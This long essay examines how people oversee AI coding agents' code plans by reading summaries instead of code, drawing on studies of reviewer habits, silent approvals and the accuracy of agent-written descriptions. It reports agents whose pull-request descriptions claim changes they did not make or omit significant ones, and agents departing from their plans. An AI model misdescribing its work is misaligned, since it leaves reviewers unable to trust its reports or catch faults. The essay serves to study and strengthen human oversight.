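| 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
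| 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

The fast inspectors found about as many errors per hour as the slow ones, but they missed far more in the code they covered, assuming the programs were equally faulty to begin with. A team with a huge backlog might reasonably accept that trade. It makes little sense for a plan that will run as soon as somebody approves it, because any fault the reviewer misses will take effect.

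The organisation that reviewed code at two speeds shows a similar pattern. Developers who reviewed their own code quickly found 14% of the defects, while their slower colleagues found 68%. Speed wasn't the only difference, since the colleagues were also new to the code. Even 200 lines an hour may be too fast. In another study in the same spreadsheet paper, Basili and Perricone reported that inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines at 50 lines an hour and in 0.6% at 200. At 50 lines an hour, the 400-line plan would take eight hours to review.

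A team can also limit the size of a change to what its reviewers have time to inspect. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer with ten minutes can inspect about 33 lines. Google's guidance to its engineers, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. The rules for stable releases of the Linux kernel set a limit of 100 lines, which would take about half an hour to review at the same rate. A 400-line change would take two hours, so a reviewer given ten minutes to approve it would have to judge most of it by something other than the code, such as a summary.

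### Review at a firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company while its code grew much faster than its supply of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a developer submits for review with a prose description, and merging it adds the change to the software. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

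The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. At 200 lines an hour, careful inspection of the median pull request would take 18 minutes instead of 11.

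| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share that got no written comment rose from about 56% to about 70%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and to have handled the extra work by approving it without comment.

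A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, because a sound change may need no comment. The records don't show whether the approver opened the code, read the description or relied on the AI tool's review. But the extra load seems to explain the decline better than special trust in AI-written code. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review.

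Supporters of lighter review can point out that quality didn't visibly drop sharply. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. Perhaps the earlier human reviews had caught little, or the automated ones made up for having fewer of them. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and incidents, and that the changes labelled as AI-authored may tend to be safer ones. A company can also undo a bad code change once somebody notices it, whereas some steps in an agent's plan are irreversible.

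The human reviews that did take place involved somewhat more discussion when the code came from AI. At the same company, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, where people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about agent-written code. However, only 6,519 of those conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and the data leave out changes that reviewers approved without comment. Reviewers can therefore spend more effort on the AI-written changes they discuss while approving many others without discussion.

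### What programmers check

Approval records can't show what a reviewer read, but an observer can see some of it. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of 19 Microsoft developers who used a coding agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, in early 2025. They worked on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. The developers thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers used the recordings to classify their actions.

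Participants using Cursor could follow the agent's steps as it worked, read its closing summary of its changes, or look at the diff, a line-by-line display of what a change adds and removes. They followed the agent live for 95% of the responses that changed code. Afterwards, they reviewed the diff for 67% of those responses and the summary for 31%. In a questionnaire at the end, they ranked detailed explanations of the changes as the least important of the agent's features. The three participants who had used Cursor before read summaries after only 18% of such responses, but looked at diffs about as often as everyone else.

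The conditions encouraged participants to look at the code. They knew the projects, a researcher was watching, and most were new to the tool. The agent also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than today's, and about half of the participants' requests for code changes asked it to improve something it had already written. People who have just seen an agent get something wrong have good reason to check its next attempt.

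Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited participants through social media, personal referrals and Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and discarded about two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or suspicious. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% of respondents compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests. Of the 202 who answered the question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

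Respondents could select several methods, and some of the 44% who didn't select diffs may have read whole files or tried out the program rather than going by summaries. The answers also describe general habits, not the share of approvals based on each method. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, and half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

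In the survey, Wu and colleagues also asked about permission for seven types of agent action, such as running a command, reading a file or connecting to an outside service. They found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters because a code plan is both a program and a request for permission to act. A programmer who would review 40 lines of code carefully in a pull request may approve the same lines without close review when they appear above an "Approve" button.

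Respondents who inspected diffs were more careful about four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to take care with these actions. If the first explanation is right, a code plan should come with a comparable display of its effects, such as a list of the accounts it will delete.

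*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, conducted in July and August 2025. One developer described reading the agent's closing summary of its changes and the logic behind them: "I can easily eyeball it and see, okay, it did the right thing". This developer was comparing the agent's work with the agent's own account of it, but also looked over the names and inputs of new functions before submitting anything, so the summary didn't completely replace the code.

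Others used different shortcuts. One found test results easier to review than code, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, although the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their plans. But a developer who worked on parts of larger systems said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues relied on this person to know exactly how the code worked.

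### What a closer look at the code achieves

Reviewers who look at the code can differ greatly in how much they check it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Some sections carried a label saying that a language model had written them, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all the code, but the same section was labelled for some participants and not others, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the label.

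Participants spent more time looking at labelled code. On one 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. They didn't read it in finer detail, though, as measured by how far their eyes jumped between points. Many had told the researchers that they reviewed such code more thoroughly, which suggests that people are poor judges of their own thoroughness. Participants therefore looked steadily at the section for only about 40 seconds with the label and 25 without it, while an inspection at 200 lines an hour would take seven and a half minutes. That is a large gap, even though the eye tracker left out very brief glances and time spent thinking or writing comments.

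The researchers put faults into the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped.

Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, while others treated it as documentation of the code. The first use is a real check, because the prompt records what somebody asked for. The second is risky, because the code may not do what the prompt asked. A reviewer who reads "warn inactive customers before deleting their accounts" above a program and takes it as a description hasn't checked whether the program sends the warning first.

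In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested how well people understood code they had built with AI help. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code, showed diffs and summarised its work. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to see all of it. The agent users built the game faster and more accurately but understood their code less well.

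Within the agent group, the seven students who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions. The six who at some point let changes through automatically, by sending the next prompt, averaged 62%, or about two fewer correct answers out of 12. Some students may have done both, and the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz before the experiment, 71% against 60%, so the way they reviewed probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. Students most often accepted changes with a single click on "Accept All", which made up about half of all their responses to the agent's edits.

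Some students felt no need to review the code because they could see the game working in a preview. Relying on the preview is sensible for checking whether a square changes when clicked. A reviewer of the account plan would need a trial run to get the same kind of evidence.

### How often the summary replaces the code

None of these studies directly measured how often reviewers approve code after reading only the summary. The closest figures come from the developers whom Kumar and colleagues watched. The 67% of responses after which they reviewed the diff and the 31% after which they reviewed the summary include 23% after which they reviewed both. Subtraction gives four groups:

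| What participants reviewed after a code change | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Only the diff | 44% |
| The diff and the summary | 23% |
| Only the summary | 8% |
| Neither | 25% |

This assumes that the 23% refers to all responses that changed code. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but the first three rows total 75%, which matches a separate statement that participants reviewed a diff or an explanation after 75% of the agent's responses of any kind. On this reading, participants who read a summary did not review the diff about a quarter of the time (8 out of 31).

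The table counts responses, and a participant might go through several rounds before being satisfied with a change. Still, participants rejected changes only about 10% of the time, so many of the responses that nobody checked afterwards must have stayed in the code, at least for a while. "Neither" is also easy to misread, because participants had usually watched the agent work. A reviewer of a code plan can't do that, since the plan hasn't run yet.

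Reviewers may read the summary and then the code much more often than they read the summary alone. On GitHub, a pull request opens with its description, and the diff is under another tab. Claude Code's approval card for workflows likewise shows the phases, and shows the script only on request. Someone who reads the code after the summary can still find the fault, but may look mainly for what the summary led them to expect. Kumar and colleagues didn't report what order participants read things in, so their figures only put an upper limit of 23% on how often people read the summary and then the diff.

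Evidence of people approving work without reading either the code or the summary is easier to find, but the figures measure different things. At the company that doubled its output, 32% of pull requests ended up with no human review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved some type of action without looking closely. Among the students with an agent, automatic acceptance made up only about 5% of responses to its edits. Averaging these figures would be misleading, and none of them estimates the share of code plans that people will approve unread.

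Companies that make coding agents can observe far more approvals than outside researchers can. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of records from millions of Claude Code sessions. According to Wu and colleagues, who cite it, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Neither result shows what people read before approving.

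An overall approval rate wouldn't show whether reviewers read the code or only the summary either. Suppose an agent submits 100 code plans, and four have faults. One reviewer reads all the code and rejects those four. Another reads only the summaries, rejects four sound plans because the wording sounds alarming, and approves the four faulty ones. Both approve 96% of the plans. If the agent improves and all 100 plans are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve all of them, and so will someone who approves every plan without reading it.

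Automatic approval makes the approval rate even harder to interpret. If users turn it on for harmless actions, the remaining prompts will mostly be for risky ones, and people may reject more of those. The approval rate would then fall even though people were reviewing fewer actions.

As a rough estimate, programmers who review short changes in projects they know may go by the summary alone about one time in twelve and skip the diff altogether about one time in three. These numbers are based on 19 people who knew they were being watched, and on models from early 2025. The true shares are probably higher for a 400-line plan at the end of a busy day. Managers who can't read code must base nearly all their approvals on the summary, a trial run or someone else's word.

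A company can better estimate how often its own reviewers go by the summary if the approval screen records whether they opened the code and for how long. Opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, but a reviewer who approved 400 lines after 20 seconds didn't inspect them.

### What pushes reviewers towards the summary

Length is the most obvious cause. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of respondents found large changes or changes to many files difficult to review, and 58% said keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was very or extremely demanding. A reviewer of the account plan has to look elsewhere for one important function, `delete_account`, and a reviewer of a longer plan spread over several files might have to do so for twenty.

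Splitting a long plan can help reviewers find errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a report by Barnard and Price that inspectors found 72% more errors in smaller modules. But four plans of 100 lines still take two hours to inspect at 200 lines an hour, and someone must also check that they work together. If the first plan chooses the accounts and the fourth deletes them, a reviewer who sees only the fourth can't tell which accounts it will delete.

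Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something, because it might have changed other parts too. A reviewer who asks for two corrections to a 400-line plan could spend six hours on three careful readings. A diff between versions would save most of that time. Without one, reviewers are tempted to read the agent's note about what it corrected instead of the code.

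Time pressure also leads reviewers to check less carefully, even when plans are short. One interviewed developer said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". In the survey, people who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, and doesn't show which came first. The record of silent approvals at the company that doubled its output is stronger evidence, because it shows what reviewers did as their workload grew.

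After fifty good plans, a reviewer has a reasonable excuse to look less closely at the next one, which is probably good too and takes as much effort to check as ever. One test manager in the eye-tracking experiment trusted AI-written code more than human code to be logically correct, and reported paying little attention to the labelled parts unless there was time to spare. The eye tracker nevertheless recorded more time on those parts, so this is not a clear example of trust reducing attention.

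The Claude Code records could fit the same explanation, since experienced users approved more automatically. But these users also interrupted more, so they may have replaced checking in advance with watching the agent work. Watching can be a good way to supervise an agent that takes one step at a time, but it is much less useful with a code plan, because a program could delete thousands of accounts before anyone stopped it.

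Hearing about failures elsewhere doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey, 70% of respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is unlikely to cause carelessness, and something the survey didn't measure may explain both. Still, telling reviewers about AI accidents probably won't get them to open the code.

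Reviewers sometimes lack the expertise to judge the code they are reading. A developer reviewing code that used an unfamiliar library told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". An approval log would show a full review, but this developer may have had little more protection than someone who read only a good summary.

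The agent's good results can also hide this lack of expertise. In the student experiment, those who had done well on the first quiz understood their code better than the others, but with an agent, both groups produced equally accurate games. A manager who looked only at the finished work would have had trouble telling who could review the next version.

People don't always review more carefully when more is at stake. In the survey, the 65 respondents who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. Some of them may work behind other safeguards that make a quick approval less dangerous. Some of the interviews do suggest that people take more care with important work. The developer who approved every line was talking about serious software, while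 another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Still, a company can't assume that reviewers will find time for a plan because it is important, so it has to put that time in their schedules. At 200 lines an hour, five 400-line plans a week would take ten hours.

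## Checking what the summary leaves out or gets wrong

A busy manager who doesn't know Python might approve the account plan after reading only this summary:

> Emails the owners of inactive accounts and deletes the accounts.

The sentence is true of the program, at least when the emails arrive, but it restores most of the ambiguity that the code removed. Readers can't tell from it that only a login counts as activity, that a blank login date counts as inactivity, or that the program deletes each account a moment after sending the email. It is vaguer than the one-sentence prose plan, which at least specified a year and described the email as a warning.

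The five invented customers from the trial run show what a reader of the summary would get wrong:

| Customer | What the manager would expect | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, a regular user | Keeps the account | Keeps the account |
| Ben, who has moved to a competitor | Emails him, then deletes the account | Emails him, then deletes the account |
| Chloe, who signed up yesterday | Keeps the account | Emails her, then deletes the account |
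| Dev, whose email address no longer works | Reaches the owner before deleting the account | Deletes the account without reaching the owner |
| Eve, who uses the phone app daily | Keeps the account | Emails her, then deletes the account |

The manager would probably also assume that Ben gets time to reply. A reader of the summary can imagine a sensible rule for new accounts, but the computer will apply the one in the code.

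### False statements, omissions and flattened conditions

Some summaries contain false statements. If the agent had written "deletes the accounts thirty days after warning their owners", someone who reads Python could check the code and see that it doesn't wait thirty days.

An omission is harder to catch because there is no statement to check. The example summary doesn't mention failed emails, and a reviewer will ask about them only if they already know emails can fail. Many omissions are harmless, since no manager needs to know that the program loads Python's date tools. A faithful summary includes everything that matters to approval, so its writer has to judge what matters. An agent that overlooked new customers when writing the program will probably overlook them when writing the summary.

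A summary can also replace an exact test with a looser phrase. For example, "inactive accounts" replaces a test for login dates that are either old or blank. Eve's account is inactive if activity means logging in, but not if it means using the service. Readers can easily miss this kind of error because the phrase is familiar and nothing seems to be missing.

A summary that omits a detail of the code can be false. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives an example from Nomad, a program that distributes work among computers. A language model described one change as a fix for "protocol version 3", omitting the "less than" in the code's test, `ProtocolVersion < 3`. The change applied only to versions before 3.

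People have also written misleading descriptions on purpose. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a 2018 change to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library, added hidden code that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets. The commit message described a routine update, and the theft went unnoticed for several months.

### How often agents misdescribe their code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, provide the largest count. They examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition. All came from open-source projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They defined message-code inconsistency as the degree to which a pull request's title and description diverge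 from its code changes, and scored each pull request with a formula:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code, $s_f$ measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files it mentions, such as tests, and $s_t$ measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A pull request counted as highly inconsistent if its score was below 0.61.

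By this measure, 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, were highly inconsistent. The rate varied from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. It was also higher for routine maintenance (4.0%) than for new features (1.5%) or tests (1.0%).

The formula looks for signs of a mismatch without comparing the description to what the code does. The example summary would probably pass, since it has ten words for ten lines of code and mentions no files. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, they agreed with 74% of the formula's warnings, but it had caught only 55% of the descriptions they considered misaligned. If those shares held for the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.4%. They may not, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover every agent, type of task and range of scores. The count also leaves out descriptions that were only partly misaligned, which could easily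 include a summary with one serious omission. The 1.7% is therefore a rough estimate of how often descriptions are badly wrong, and a poor guide to how often they lack something a reviewer needs.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or fully misaligned descriptions by hand:

| Problem with the description | Share |
|---|---|
| It claims changes that the agent didn't make | 45.4% |
| It omits significant changes | 22.0% |
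| It is generic or unfinished text | 18.8% |
| Other kinds | 13.8% |

Claims of changes that didn't exist made up 74% of Copilot's cases, while omissions were the most common problem for Cursor (53%) and Devin (41%). The true share of omissions may be higher than the table shows, because the researchers used the formula to find many of the 432 cases. The formula is better at detecting a mention of tests that the agent never touched than a missing sentence about blank dates.

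### Rejected and delayed pull requests

Developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so the gap by itself doesn't show that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject the code because of them. Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and developers accepted only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 83%.

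Some of these pull requests were probably unfinished jobs. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer would reject an empty change however well the agent described it. But inconsistent pull requests were accepted less often even after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so unfinished Copilot jobs may not fully explain the lower acceptance rate.

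The inconsistent pull requests that developers accepted took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for other merged ones. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per pull request. But this is elapsed time, not working time, and inconsistent pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others. They may simply have waited longer for someone to look at them.

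Developers merged 115 pull requests with highly inconsistent descriptions. These are the closest cases to someone approving code with a bad summary, although the reviewers may have read the code and decided the description didn't matter.

### Other counts of inaccurate descriptions

Liu and colleagues found a much higher rate of errors by reading messages closely. They had three small language models describe 268 code changes and labelled the results by hand. Depending on the model, between 14% and 22% of the messages contained a hallucination, usually text that conflicted with the code. The labellers were unsure about another 6% to 16%. Today's coding agents use far stronger models, so these rates don't apply to them. The study counted uninformative messages separately, so a true but vague summary like the example wouldn't have added to the hallucination rate.

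Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) offer a closer parallel to code plans. Their members vote on proposals, which can contain code that runs on a blockchain if the vote passes. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) reports on software that compared descriptions with code across 25,051 proposals. Only 5,903 proposals had both a description and code, and 3,830 of those descriptions (65%) were incomplete. The software classed none as contradicting the code.

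The comparison counted a description as incomplete if it left out even one function or value, and many of the missing details may not have mattered to voters. It counted a contradiction only when a description denied something the code did. People probably wrote most of these descriptions, since the proposals date from before March 2024. Still, the result shows that a group can approve code for years when most of the descriptions are true but incomplete.

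### Why similarity scores miss omissions

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, January 2026) was published in the same month as Gong's results and has a more reassuring finding from the same collection of pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The average similarity, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. They concluded that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their code.

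The score comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Texts about similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ line up:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but an invented example with four shows the problem. Suppose the numbers measure how much a text concerns accounts, emails, deletion and failed emails. The account program might get (4, 2, 2, 1), and a summary that never mentions failed emails might get (4, 2, 2, 0). Their similarity is $24 / (5\sqrt{24})$, or about 0.98. Leaving out the rule that makes Dev lose an account without warning lowers the score by only 0.02.

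A score of 0.94 is also hard to interpret. Half of the agents' descriptions scored between 0.91 and 0.96, and even the lowest scored 0.72. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report what a description would score against the diff from an unrelated pull request. If that score were 0.90, most of the 0.94 would reflect the general resemblance between any description of software and any code. They also measured shared vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words, and found averages of only 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people.

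Ogenrwot and Businge calculated the scores after removing the plus and minus signs that mark added and deleted lines. If one change adds a thirty-day wait to the account plan and another removes it, both diffs contain the same text without the signs, so the description "adds a thirty-day wait" gets the same score for either change. They also left out every pull request that developers hadn't merged, which excludes most of those Gong and colleagues found highly inconsistent.

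In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared the description of a whole pull request with the short messages developers attach to its commits, the saved steps of a code change. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. Leaving the same fact out of both texts does not lower the score. On messages for single commits, agents did slightly better than people. That may be a hint that agents find it harder to summarise a long plan than a single step, but the differences are small, and Pham and Ghaleb warn that their scores may not capture factual correctness.

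Gong and colleagues tested whether similarity scores from an embedding model could expose bad descriptions, as an alternative to their formula. The model flagged 60% of all pull requests, and in the hand-labelled sample only 8% of its warnings were correct. Liu and colleagues found that single automatic measures, including embedding similarity, were only slightly better than chance at identifying inaccurate commit messages. A high similarity score is reasonable evidence that a summary concerns the right program, but not that the summary is faithful.

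### When the description is accurate

A reviewer may fail to find faults in a plan even when the summary has no errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with business professionals. A language model wrote and ran code, which the participants never saw, to analyse 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for an imaginary television company. It then explained its methods and results. The researchers checked every explanation by hand and corrected it where necessary, so that it described the code accurately and fully in language a non-specialist could follow.

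Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development reviewed eight of these analyses. None had professional experience of programming or data science. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

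The participants didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In one task, the AI had to explain sudden peaks in sales and ignored the time of year. Most participants missed this, although marketers know that people buy more before holidays.

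Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than missing elements. When the AI prepared the data for predicting sales, for instance, nobody named the factors it should have added. Some criticisms were wrong. One manager thought the AI should have used more of the data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and gave them new analyses of the same tasks, with each method set out in clearly separated steps. For half the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. The clearest effect was on one simple flaw. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000.

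| Form of the explanation | Participants who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The steps may have made the single price easier to see. But with so few people, the difference between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 could easily be chance, and the improvement disappeared when the researchers added alternatives. On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. Writing a summary as steps is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

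The surveys have other limits. Participants listed shortcomings but didn't approve or reject anything, so someone who listed none might still have refused to act on the analysis. The researchers counted any valid flaw that they or a participant named, and some of these were possible improvements rather than reasons for rejection. No group saw the code, so the results don't show whether people do better or worse with an accurate description than with the program itself.

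An accurate summary of the account plan would read much like the explicit prose version, which mentions accounts with no login date and immediate deletion. These results suggest that some managers would miss the fault in that version, even though it seems easy to see, because they would still have to connect "no login date" with customers who signed up yesterday, just as the marketing professionals had to connect a peak in sales with a holiday.

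### What remains when the reviewer reads only the summary

For a reviewer who reads only the summary, code has no advantage over prose, because the approval depends on a few sentences of ordinary language either way. A manager who approves the account plan from its ten-word summary hasn't checked the conditions, however precisely the program states them.

But the company still has the exact program that will run, whereas an agent would reinterpret a prose plan as it worked. By itself, this advantage can also lead to a worse result, because the program will certainly delete Chloe's day-old account, while an agent following the prose plan might have hesitated over it.

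The fixed text is more valuable because other people and software can inspect it before it runs. A programmer can read it, a tester can try it on invented customers, and another model can compare it with the summary. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models make that comparison. They had a language model rewrite accurate commit messages so that each contained a known kind of error, then asked six other models whether each message matched its diff. The three most accurate did as follows:

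| Model | Caught invented changes | Caught omitted changes | Caught false purposes | Wrongly flagged accurate messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 96% | 81% | 52% | 11% |
| Kimi-K2 | 94% | 85% | 67% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84% | 73% | 50% | 11% |

The last column requires a correction to the paper. According to its abstract, the models caught an average of 86% of inaccurate messages and passed 64% of accurate ones. The results for each kind of error are consistent with these figures only if the two are swapped.

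All three models caught most omissions, though they caught inventions more often. That is far better than a reviewer could do with the summary alone, which gives no sign that anything is missing. The changes were short, though, averaging 36 lines, and only 176 of the messages had omissions. Newer models may do better. False purposes were the hardest to catch, probably because code often doesn't show why somebody wanted it.

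A tool like this would also raise many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 summaries are inaccurate, which is close to the rate in Gong's pull requests. The model gpt-oss-20B caught 80% of all inaccurate messages, so it would find about 16 of the 20, but it would also flag a little over 100 accurate ones. About seven of every eight alarms would be false. Even so, a reviewer would have to compare only about 120 summaries with the code instead of 1,000.

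Colleagues and software can also inspect a prose plan, and they might flag "inactive" as unclear, but approving the wording doesn't determine what the agent will do.

Code also lets the company discover a bad summary later. If Chloe complains, the company can open the program it approved, find `account.last_login is None`, and see that the summary left out blank dates. It can then apply the same test to a backup of the database and list everyone else who lost an account for that reason. With a prose plan, the agent's log might show which accounts it deleted, but the company would have trouble proving that the agent broke the plan, because "inactive for a year" could be read to include a customer who had never logged in. The agent might also have applied different rules to different accounts, in which case no single test would find everyone affected.

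These advantages only help if the company keeps the program, the summary and the exact version of the library together, and someone inspects them, preferably before the run. Reading the program may not be enough. The malicious change to event-stream added a second package with the theft hidden inside it, so an inspector would have had to examine that package too. If the only check is a manager reading the summary, any faults in the program will take effect along with its intended steps.

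## Tying the summary to the code

An agent could write "Emails the owners of inactive accounts and deletes the accounts" without looking at its own program, because the sentence does little more than restate the manager's request. A company can change how the agent writes summaries so that they depend on the code, or it can accompany each summary with evidence of what the program does.

### Restating the request from the code

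Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024), in *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, described a system for people who can't check code themselves. It works in a loop:

1. The user asks for something in ordinary language, and a model writes a program to do it.
2. The model turns the program back into prose. For a database query, it writes a new version of the user's question. For Python, it writes a short description of the program's logic.
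3. The user compares this prose with what they wanted and describes any mismatch.
4. The model corrects the program, and the loop continues until the user is satisfied or gives up.

In one example, someone asked how many different left-handed winners had played in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The model's query also required the losers not to be left-handed. The restated question mentioned this extra condition, so a user who knew no SQL could see it.

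For the account plan, the restated request might be:

> Delete the accounts of people who have never logged in, or who last logged in more than 365 days ago, after trying to email them a warning.

A manager who asked to clear out accounts that nobody uses would have a reasonable chance of noticing the phrase "never logged in", which wasn't in the request.

Yan and colleagues tested the system on undergraduates with little or no programming experience. Ten used IntelliExplain and ten used an ordinary chatbot. Both groups worked on ten SQL tasks and ten Python tasks that GPT-3.5, the model behind both tools, had got wrong on its first attempt.

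| | Ordinary chatbot | IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| SQL tasks solved | 10% | 22% |
| Python tasks solved | 26% | 52% |
| Average time per SQL task | 148 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average time per Python task | 181 seconds | 153 seconds |

The success rates doubled, but participants still failed most of the SQL tasks. The restatement may not account for all of the improvement, because IntelliExplain also showed the results of running the code and the chatbot didn't. The reported p-values for success, 0.042 for SQL and 0.021 for Python, match one-sided tests over the ten tasks. Two-sided tests would double them, so the SQL improvement could more easily be due to chance.

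The explanations were accurate but often left out the mistake. Yan and colleagues checked 30 explanations of faulty SQL programs and 30 of faulty Python programs. Of the SQL explanations, 29 matched the code, but only about half of those revealed the error. All 30 Python explanations matched the code, and two-thirds revealed the error.

The SQL prompt may have encouraged these omissions. It included the user's original question so that the restatement would use similar wording and be easier to compare. But a model that has just read "clear out the accounts that nobody uses" may still write "unused accounts" when the code contains `is None`. For a plan that deletes data, withholding the request is safer, even if the restatement is then harder to compare.

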